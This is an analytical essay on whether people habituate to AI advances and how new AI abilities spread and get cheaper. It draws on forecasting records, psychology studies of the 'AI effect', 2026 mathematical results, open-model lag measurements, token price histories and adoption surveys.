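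This kind of prediction is easier in chess than it may be for the future. The spectator knows what the master wants, what counts as winning and which moves the rules allow. With a superintelligence, people might know none of these things. If its goals are uncertain, we can infer from its competence that it will probably achieve them, but not what they are. Its opponent may also be a machine of similar strength, and ratings can't be used to predict who will win a game between equals. And no one has a complete list of the possible moves, since physics allows technologies that nobody has thought of.

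People could still safely predict that a superintelligence can't send a signal faster than light or run a data centre without power. If engineers had succeeded in giving it a known goal, people could also predict that it would meet that goal somehow. They could not predict which industries it would build first, or how an election would go under its influence.

Mathematics offers a small example of an outcome that people could describe before they could foresee the method. Mathematicians studied the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century without knowing how to prove it. They could say what a proof would establish because the goal was clear and a proof can be checked. Vinge's argument is strongest where the goal is unclear and the result can't be checked, as in politics or war.

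### Ordinary uncertainty or a closing horizon

A prediction horizon is the distance into the future beyond which forecasts are no better than guesses. If Vinge was right and superhuman minds are close, the horizon should be shrinking. The missed forecasts on mathematics and research might look like a sign of this, but they might also be the usual result of extrapolating any exponential with slightly wrong numbers.

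Suppose two forecasters agree that AI's gain in coding is growing exponentially, but one thinks it doubles every 5 months and the other every 3.5. Their forecasts differ by a factor of two after one year, four after two years and more than eight after three. If a company can plan for a fourfold error but no more, its horizon is two years. If progress were twice as fast, with doublings every 2.5 or 1.75 months, the forecasts would differ fourfold after one year, so the horizon would halve. The company could still plan five to seven doublings ahead, but those doublings would take one year instead of two.

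Faster growth alone can reduce how many years ahead forecasts hold. If AI progress were approaching the kind of horizon Vinge described, forecasts would hold for fewer doublings too, and correcting the growth rate would not fix this. We would also expect surprises in every direction, including events that nobody had thought to ask about.

Most of the record fits the ordinary explanation. The errors on capabilities were mostly in the same direction. Todd attributes his to assuming that progress would slow halfway back to its pre-2024 pace, and to reading benchmark scores on a linear scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial although it is a doubling. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts were more accurate from then on. Forecasters also named the right events, such as an AI solving a Millennium problem, but got the dates wrong.

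The AI Futures Project's surprise is harder to explain away, since the group had revised its forecasts less than three months before. A result that a model gives a 4% chance should turn up occasionally, but its forecasts depended on this quantity most. However, METR's estimate is rough. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 times the old one, which would put AI's share at about 1.24 rather than 1.7 and make the surprise much smaller. The AI Futures Project's stated uncertainty was also wide. In August, the middle 80% of Kokotajlo's range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and his co-author Eli Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A shift of a year or two falls well inside either range.

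Mowshowitz argues that small differences in how fast something accelerates can lead to very different arrival dates, and suggests that people prepare both for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving then. Someone who takes that advice can forecast only about a year ahead on the most important question in the field. Uncertain growth rates are enough to explain this uncomfortably short horizon. Vinge's argument concerns what happens after machines surpass people at setting the direction of events, whereas forecasters have so far been trying to predict when machines will reach that point.

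## Whether people stop marvelling at what AI can do

Forecasters write down what they expect, so anyone can later check how surprised they should be, but there is no such record of people's amazement. Altman's line about wonders becoming routine appeals to the common experience of being astonished by a new AI ability one month and bored by it the next. At least four different things could be happening in such cases.

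Someone who dictates a message to a phone for the first time may be delighted, then hardly notice it a month later. This is habituation, the weakening of a response as its cause repeats or continues. If the same person complains a year later that the phone misspelt a surname, their standard of comparison has moved from typing by hand to a phone that makes no mistakes. Daniel Pauly, a marine biologist, called this a shifting baseline in 1995, after noticing that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. Someone else may insist that dictation was never a sign of intelligence, only statistics. Dismissing an ability because a machine has acquired it is called the AI effect. The engineers who built the phone may stop testing it on clear recordings and switch to noisy restaurants because every program now transcribes clear recordings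 perfectly, which is a good reason to change the test.

These changes can happen separately. A chess fan can marvel at the best programs every day and still deny that they think, and engineers can stop using a test while its results still amaze everyone else.

### When a new standard is fair

About 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler described the AI effect with a line that, according to his *CV*, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was talking about people who define humanity by its intelligence, and who must therefore deny that anything a machine or an animal can do is intelligence. People usually misquote him as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", which sounds like a joke about a research field that never gets credit for its successes.

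The historian Pamela McCorduck found the same habit throughout the early history of AI. Whenever someone got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, critics replied "but that's not thinking". Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, objects that nobody calls a task unintelligent until a machine can do it. He argues that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness and can't separate the two, so because they are sure that a machine isn't aware, they conclude that it isn't intelligent. This may well describe some critics, but their objections could still be right even if their motives are bad.

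A standard changed after a machine's success can still be fair, because people may have learned something about the task from that success, for example that it has a shortcut. A better test than timing is whether the reason for the new standard would still apply if a human had produced the same result in the same way. When a student passes an exam by memorising last year's answers, the examiner rightly sets new questions, and would do the same for a machine. An examiner who admires an essay but lowers the mark after learning that a machine wrote it has reacted only to the author. Timing is still useful evidence, because nobody can tailor an objection to a result that hasn't happened yet.

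*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) tested directly for the unfair kind of change. It used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in 99 ways, and GPT-4's versions of the same exercises. The 556 participants saw the passages with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. They favoured passages labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points. Thirteen AI models did the same task and showed a bias of 34.3 points, so human pride can't be the whole explanation. The models may have picked up the attitude from their training text. Readers can have good reasons to care who wrote something, such as a memoir, but those reasons hardly apply to an exercise in style.

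### What psychologists have measured

Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro, psychologists then at Stanford, became interested in the AI effect when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best players at the board game Go. People who discussed it sounded defensive, and the talk drifted to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the experiment that grew out of this observation. Monin and Santoro listed twenty human attributes, including ten abilities that AI shares, such as using logic and language and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctive to humans, such as humour, morality and love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a much bigger gap between humans and AI on the distinctive ones.

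About 800 people then read an article, half about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did. In another experiment, telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. But people did not rate logic or language as less essential, as the researchers had expected them to.

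This supports only half of the usual story. People gave more weight to love, but if they demoted every ability that machines acquired, they should also have given less weight to logic, and they didn't. However, the question was about being human, and Tesler's line is about intelligence, so someone could call logic essential to humans and still deny that a machine using it is intelligent.

AI can also have the opposite effect on how people see each other. In the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, when machines had social and emotional abilities, people credited them with something like a human mind, and then saw real employees as less human and treated them worse. The effect was weaker when the machines also had abilities that no human has.

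Santoro and Monin ran their studies before ChatGPT came out. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they wondered whether people would eventually get used to AI's advances and stop feeling a need to redefine themselves. Their experiments can't show whether this will happen, because the researchers measured people shortly after a single reminder about AI. To observe habituation, researchers would need to ask the same people about the same ability repeatedly over months of use.

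Research on weather has measured a shifting baseline much better. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets sent in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the tweets about weather and compared the temperature with the local average for that week in the 1980s. Counties had warmed or cooled by different amounts, so the researchers could see how the same weather affected people with different recent experience.

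Unusual cold in an already cold season got people talking in places where it was new, but not where it had returned for more than five years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier. The researchers applied this moving standard to a projected century of strong warming and found that Americans would still find 26% of years cooler than expected.

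They also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made people gloomier after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had come to expect such temperatures and stopped remarking on them.

Happiness research gives another reason not to treat habituation as a law. In 1978, Philip Brickman and two colleagues published the best-known study of hedonic adaptation, the return of happiness towards its usual level after good or bad fortune. The 22 lottery winners they interviewed rated their happiness at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for people who had not won, and took less pleasure in ordinary things such as talking with a friend. But in a much larger survey of Swedish lottery players, published by Erik Lindqvist and colleagues in 2020, winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. Richard Lucas found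 that people who became disabled recovered little of their lost life satisfaction in the following years. How far people adapt depends on what has happened to them and whether it keeps affecting their lives.

The five-year figure from the weather study is unlikely to apply to AI. The third week of January comes once a year, so five years of strange Januaries give people in a county about five experiences, whereas a programmer can use a new model five times in a morning. Everyone also feels the weather, but most people know AI's most impressive work only from headlines. The finding that people can stop remarking on something and still feel its effects is more likely to apply, because it doesn't depend on how fast the baseline moves.

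### Chess, Go, conversation and a last exam

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the book that made Tesler's line famous, Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Kasparov lost a single game to Deep Blue, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

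Hofstadter's reaction looks like a typical example of the AI effect, but his reason meets the criterion, because a person who won by checking millions of positions and could do nothing else would not seem a deep thinker either. He had been wrong about chess, and he learned why from the way Deep Blue won.

That reason applies less well to AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Go has far too many positions for brute-force search, so AlphaGo had studied human games and played against itself to learn which moves looked promising. Hardly any professional would have considered its 37th move in the second game, and commentators first took it for a mistake. Krašovec discusses critics who have since belittled AlphaGo because it isn't sentient. Their point is fair if the question is whether AlphaGo has experiences, but it is an unfair judgment of AlphaGo's skill, since nobody had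 made sentience a requirement for playing Go well until a machine could play it well.

Alan Turing expected the reverse of the AI effect. According to The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, he predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years the general public would have no qualms about saying that computers think. The test named after him measures whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat with a human and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then say which was the human. People picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular sort of person. Public opinion did not change as Turing had predicted.

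AI researchers had good reason to be unimpressed, because they had lost interest in the test before a strong program passed it. A review in Prospect, written about 2020, describes such demonstrations as unfashionable in serious AI and "beside the point". The 2025 results also support this view, because ELIZA, a crude 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, still fooled people 23% of the time.

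Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in many fields. When it came out in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools such as web search. The exam's makers have since released a refined version with 1,000 questions.

Replacing the exam doesn't look like moving the goalposts, despite the exam's name. The original paper warned that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show an ability to do research. It also said that models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. The questions needed refining too. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers in chemistry and biology, and such errors would lower a human candidate's score as well.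 It would be unfair, though, to conclude that the questions were never hard just because models now do well on them.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Repeated AI successes had not made mathematicians hard to impress by late November. AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem on fluid flow in September and hundreds more open problems in October. On 26 October, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves three of them. Many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on the hypothesis. Researchers posted simpler versions of the refutation within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential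 Time Refutation*.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November astonished them anyway. The specialist Brian Conrey told AFP that it might be "the biggest thing I think that's ever happened in mathematics", a remark Bauschard quotes. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on the proof, wrote that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled" near the finish line, in a letter reproduced at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summed up his thoughts on the recent results by writing the same two-word expletive four times. The number theorist Jack Thorne's talk on the proof in Cambridge "nearly burst the lecture theatre" (Plus Maths interviews him in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*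 (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to AlphaGo's 37th move.

Specialists may be slower to lose their amazement because they know what the old limits were. In October, OpenAI released a proof about the exponent of matrix multiplication, a number that describes how quickly the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers had lowered the best known upper limit for it from 2.376 to 2.371. The new proof lowered it to 2.25, a reduction more than twenty times as large as the one made in those 34 years. Someone who has never heard of the exponent would not see why 2.25 is remarkable, but the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the result to Bob Beamon's long jump at the 1968 Olympics, which beat the world record by 55 centimetres.

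Yet mathematicians were also getting used to AI as a tool. In late November, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. These disclosures don't show how much the AI did or how its users felt about it, but using a tool is no longer remarkable when half of a profession's papers involve it. Many of the same people were amazed by what AI had just achieved, so people can evidently get used to using AI every day and still be astonished by a new result.

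People may tire of the words used to describe AI advances before they stop marvelling at the advances themselves. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) anticipated the complaint that "If every event changes everything, then nothing changes at all", and replied that the events really were that big. But readers who have seen the same headline about every product launch may well skip it when it is accurate.

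The Riemann hypothesis is also a fair test, because people named it decades in advance. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that, over three decades, it was the mathematical result people most often chose as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A sceptic therefore can't object, as one reasonably could before November, that AI had solved whichever famous problems happened to suit it.

Some mathematicians and philosophers want a different standard. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the field's biggest problems a week earlier. The signatories granted that AI could now solve major open problems in many fields. They objected to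 AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians want understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it.

The signatories' demand for understanding is an old one, though its timing looks suspicious. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. They used a computer to check the many cases, and mathematicians complained that the proof explained little. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that the point of mathematics is human understanding. This isn't the AI effect, because the demand also applies to humans and the signatories didn't deny what AI had achieved.

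But mathematicians haven't always lived up to the standard themselves. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes a lecture from the summer of 2026 in which Terence Tao asked for less emphasis on being the first to solve a problem and more on digesting proofs. This amounts to an admission that the profession rewarded being first for as long as humans were the ones solving problems first. Mathematicians have long valued understanding, but they now give it more weight than they used to.

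De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that mathematicians should rethink what they want from a proof. They think a proof should be intelligible to humans, who can share it and learn from its ideas. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as some 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. His attempt at a prose version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

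Buzzard's remark is fair, since it would also apply to a human who produced the same code. Calling the triumph empty is harder to justify. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that many people regard a fully formal proof as the gold standard. In one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points to the classification of finite simple groups. That argument took people decades and fills thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it, but mathematicians count it as a proof. Anyone who rejects Claude's proof for being too large to understand would have to reject this one too, or explain the difference.

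This criticism may also become outdated. Within a week of the announcement, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If mathematicians find a version they can read, they will understand why the theorem is true. But much of the credit for showing that it is true will still belong to the unreadable version.

### A singularity that people stopped noticing

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argued that the singularity has already happened. (An event's past light cone is everything that could have affected it.) Shalizi, who called this a "semi-crank pet notion", identified the singularity with the Industrial Revolution and thought it was over by the end of 1918. In his account, the usual predictions about the singularity had already come true by then. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to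 predict where it would lead. Railways and telegraphs abolished old limits of space and time, and people came to depend on machines. The market and modern bureaucracy, which he described as vast inhuman systems for processing information, took control of human lives. He suggested that science fiction keeps putting the singularity in the future because people are still trying to make sense of the one that already happened.

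Much of this argument is persuasive if "singularity" means accelerating change. The economist Brad DeLong, who takes it up, writes that the pattern of working life even in the oldest professions would be almost unrecognisable to our ancestors. He divides the transformation into two stages, one up to 1870 and one from 1870 to 2010, which makes it harder to say when it was over. The argument doesn't fit an intelligence explosion, because humans designed every steam engine, and a bureaucracy is not a mind that can design a better mind. But it shows that an enormous transformation can feel ordinary to those who live after it. So the fact that people today don't feel they are living in a singularity is weak evidence that they aren't.

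David Nye's history *American Technological Sublime* (1994) describes how Americans once gathered to marvel at canals, railways, great bridges and electrically lit cities, much as others travelled to see waterfalls and mountains, and how that awe faded. As each marvel became familiar, the next had to be bigger or stranger to produce the same awe.

Much of this happened because people died and others took their place. A child born beside a railway was never amazed by it. The baseline of Pauly's fisheries scientists changed in the same way, as each generation of scientists replaced the last. Altman claims that the same people get used to AI within months or years, which a history spanning generations can't establish. That history does suggest that children who have talked to machines for as long as they can remember won't find it strange.

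### Less amazed but more worried

Public opinion about AI has shifted toward concern, rather than simply from wonder to indifference. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. Most of the increase came when chatbots were new, but the share was still 50% in 2025, after two more years of exposure.

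AI then became an issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI probably decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's own groups did poorly. Few candidates would campaign on something they thought everybody took for granted, but they choose their themes for many reasons, so this is weaker evidence about voters' feelings than a survey would be.

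The surveys and campaigns don't show that people are still amazed by AI, since a voter can find chatbots boring and still be furious about an electricity bill. The weather study likewise found that people stopped remarking on extreme temperatures that still made them miserable. Psychologists also recognise an opposite of habituation, sensitisation, in which a repeated stimulus provokes a stronger response, often because it is painful or threatening. Altman may be right that wonder fades, but "routine" also suggests that people have accepted AI, and the surveys and campaigns contradict that.

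### Amazement as evidence about pace

Vinge listed the quick fading of wonder among the signs that a singularity was near. Sceptics sometimes argue the other way, that people are bored with AI because it has stopped improving. Neither inference is safe, and a simple model shows why. Suppose people compare the best current model with what they were used to L years ago, while AI improves by v points a year on some scale. The gap that impresses them is then

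v × L

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. With a lag of two years, the gap grows from 12 points to 28, so people should be more than twice as impressed. But if the lag has shrunk to about ten months, because people now use AI daily and read about it constantly, the gap is still about 12 points and people would be no more impressed than before. If the lag shrank further, they would be less impressed even though AI was improving faster.

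People can also learn to expect the trend itself. Then only a change of pace surprises them, however fast progress already is. Astonishment depends on which problem was solved, so it isn't a reliable sign of faster progress either. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make headlines, while an equally difficult proof of an obscure conjecture might impress only a few specialists.

Written forecasts are a better gauge than feelings because they record what people expected before the event. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled in the 2040s, and just before the announcement its forecast was still around 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026. The proof therefore came as a surprise, which is some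 evidence that AI was improving at mathematics faster than forecasters had assumed.

Expectations then moved much faster than they do for the weather. Computer scientists have long wondered whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, a question known as P versus NP. In the week of the Riemann announcement, betting-market odds that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from about 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks this was an overreaction, but that the old odds were too low. If AI does settle the question next year, people who believed the new odds will be far less amazed than they would have been by the same result before the announcement.

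## How new AI abilities spread, get cheaper and stop being an advantage

People can lose interest in an AI ability long before any business depends on it, so the economic half of Altman's sentence needs separate evidence. Email is table stakes for law firms because they all need it and none gains an advantage from it. An AI ability becomes table stakes, if it ever does, in four stages. Somebody builds a machine that has it, other people gain access to it, they use it regularly, and finally having it no longer gives anyone an advantage.

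Progress can stall between any two of these stages. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers from a model that nobody outside the company could use. AT&T began selling video calls in Pittsburgh in 1970, but hardly anyone subscribed. Altman reported in August 2025 that before GPT-5 came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used a reasoning model on a given day, although they had had access for months. GPT-5 switched to reasoning automatically, so users no longer had to select it themselves, and the share rose to 7% within days.

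A firm can keep an advantage even when its competitors regularly use the same AI model. If two law firms use the same model every day, but only one has thirty years of well-indexed contracts for it to search, that firm can keep winning clients. Nicholas Carr argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003 that computers no longer gave companies an advantage because everyone could buy the same ones. Critics replied that companies differ in how they use them. The critics' argument also applies to AI models, because buying one is much easier than reorganising a firm around it.

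### How quickly rivals catch up

Rivals can catch up with the company that has the best model because they read the same papers, hire one another's staff and sometimes train their own models on a stronger model's answers. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, affect competition most because their developers can't withdraw them and any firm with enough chips can sell access to them.

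*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other measurements give longer delays, as the table shows. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested hacking skills.

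| What the tests measure | Source | Open models' lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 |
| General ability (ECI), average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | 4–7 |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 |

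The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that open models lag by more than three months. Developers can train towards questions they have seen, so private questions better predict how a model will do on new work. The method also tends to understate the lag, because closed models improve in jumps and an open model that barely beats the old record counts as having caught up to the date of the next jump. Epoch AI put the lag at four months, but the average gap it found, 8 points on its index, equals nearly seven months of progress at the recent average pace.

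It isn't clear that open models are catching up faster than they used to. The lag AISI measured was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since shrunk. But Raschka's lags for several releases show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. The 71 days may also be too low, because Raschka's record starts in May 2024. Counting back 71 days from Llama's release gives 13 May, the day GPT-4o came out, and an older model may have reached the same score earlier.

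When the frontier speeds up, a constant lag in time becomes a wider gap in ability. Three months of progress added 1.5 ECI points at the pace of the best non-reasoning models and adds 3.5 at the pace of reasoning models.

These lags show how long a developer has an ability to itself, but they tell us much less about how long its customers keep an advantage. A law firm can subscribe to the best public model on the day it comes out, but so can its competitors. For businesses that buy AI, public release removes most of the advantage at once, and the rest depends on how quickly each business learns to use the model well.

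### From twenty dollars to seven cents

Models as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, became a cheap commodity in less than two years. The table gives the price of processing a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. The first and last prices are from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* and are for models that matched GPT-3.5's score on a test of general knowledge.

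| Date | Event | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI sells GPT-3.5 to developers and launches ChatGPT | $20 |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2 |
| July 2024 | An open model, Llama 3.1 405B, passes GPT-3.5 Turbo | Free to download, but costly to run |
| October 2024 | Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B offers similar ability | $0.07 |

The July 2024 date comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which averaged four benchmarks. On that measure, open models took sixteen months to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only seven months, until December 2024, to come within a point and a half of GPT-4o. The price fell 286-fold in 23 months, halving about every twelve weeks. OpenAI made the first tenfold cut itself, well before any open model was as good, so copying by rivals can't be the only cause. Better algorithms and smaller models had already made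 the ability cheaper to supply.

Other levels of ability have fallen in price at very different rates. In March 2025, Epoch AI compared several benchmarks and found that the price of a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The steepest falls were recent and covered short periods, so they may not last. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a slower decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

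The latest frontier abilities have gone through the early stages even faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a similar score, 52 days later and released its weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison 2026) lists its price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5.

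Token prices can be a poor guide to what a task costs, because models differ in how much they write to complete it. A Korean news report, *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026), puts the cost of Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2.11 per test task, 2.8 times cheaper than Opus 5.5, though Kimi is slower and gives longer answers.

Anthropic could still charge more because it had a newer, better model. By December, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, compared with 337 for Kimi. The newsletter Interconnects describes this as a general pattern, in which open models sharply cut the cost of a task once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A company can charge extra for a given level of ability only for months, but the same few companies can profit for years if they keep producing the best model.

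Altman expects the cost of intelligence to eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. He says the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, so at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would pay for the electricity of about 29,000 queries. That leaves plenty of room for prices to fall for short questions, though an agent that works for hours uses far more electricity. Electricity is a small part of the cost today because chips are expensive and wear out or become obsolete. The cost of intelligence won't approach that of electricity while chips are scarce.

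### Who gets the benefit

Suppose every accounting firm in a town spends $100 to prepare a tax return and charges $110. One of them uses AI to cut its cost to $60 and lowers its price to $100, so it earns $40 a return instead of $10. Its rivals then buy the same software, and competition drives the price down to $66. Customers now save $44 a return, and any firm that still spends $100 has to close. The remaining firms need the AI to stay in business, but they earn only $6 a return, less than they did before any of them had it.

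Companies that invent things also usually keep little of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that nearly all the rest had gone to consumers through lower prices. Lower prices depend on competition, so if the town had only one accountant, the price of a tax return could stay at $110.

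Company profits are therefore a poor test of whether AI is useful. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as the year before. That could mean that AI has achieved little at the other 63%, or that competition has passed the gains to customers. Productivity figures are a better test, because the accounting firms' output per hour would have risen in either market.

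### Wide use and deep use

A quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it every day. The figures for businesses and employees can both be right, because the Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a bank as one business each, and many people use a chatbot at work without their employer having adopted AI. McKinsey's sample must differ from the Census Bureau's, since a larger share of its companies report an effect on profit than the Census Bureau finds using AI at all.

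By these figures, software companies may be close to needing AI to compete, but most businesses don't need it yet if three-quarters of them can survive without it.

How often people use AI doesn't show how much work it does. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI was involved in 4.1% of US work hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025. If AI saved a fifth of the time in those hours, it would free up only 1.1% of all working time. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, but a more recent paper by Federal Reserve economists, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), similarly concludes that adoption is growing fast but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

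Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, divides companies into three groups in an interview with a Chinese business newspaper (冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Most have not used AI on any scale. Some have become less productive for now, because they have hired people to work out how to use it and have gained little so far. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it and gained a lot. Furman adds that even if the models never improved again, companies could still gain a great deal, because they use only a small part of what the models can do.

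### AI as a normal technology

The main rival to the singularity view centers on the gap between what AI can do and how much people use it. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people should think of it as a tool they can control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

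"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention (better models), application (products built on them) and diffusion (people and organisations changing how they work). However fast invention moves, the speed of diffusion depends on training, laws, contracts, liability and habit. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and reorganised the work.

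If a technology takes two years to invent, three to turn into products and twenty to spread, it needs 25 years to have its full effect. AI that made invention ten times faster would shorten this to 23.2 years. Weak-link models of research use the same reasoning, but here the slow link is a hospital or a court rather than a shortage of chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the hospital software company Epic. It did well in Epic's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a real hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases and gave many false alarms. Hospitals therefore have good reason to demand years of evidence before they trust the next tool.

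#### Why AI might spread differently

Electricity needed wires, generators and new factories, while a chatbot reaches any phone through existing networks. Alexander Bick and colleagues found that about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers and the internet spread more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that trying a chatbot is very different from reorganising work around it, and the figures for work hours support their point.

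Scott Alexander, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), replied that people don't wait for their institutions, and that doctors and lawyers were already asking chatbots for help whether or not anyone had approved it. He is right, which helps explain why Gallup finds so many more users than the Census Bureau does. But a doctor who checks a diagnosis on a phone saves a few minutes without changing how the hospital runs.

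Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more serious objection in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Companies have to redesign their work around electric motors or today's chatbots, but they already know how to take on a new employee. If AI becomes able to join a firm as a remote worker who reads the manuals, attends meetings and asks colleagues questions, it could adapt to the firm, making most of the redesign unnecessary. This would remove the delays caused by reorganising but not those caused by law, such as a hospital's need for someone to take responsibility for a prescription.

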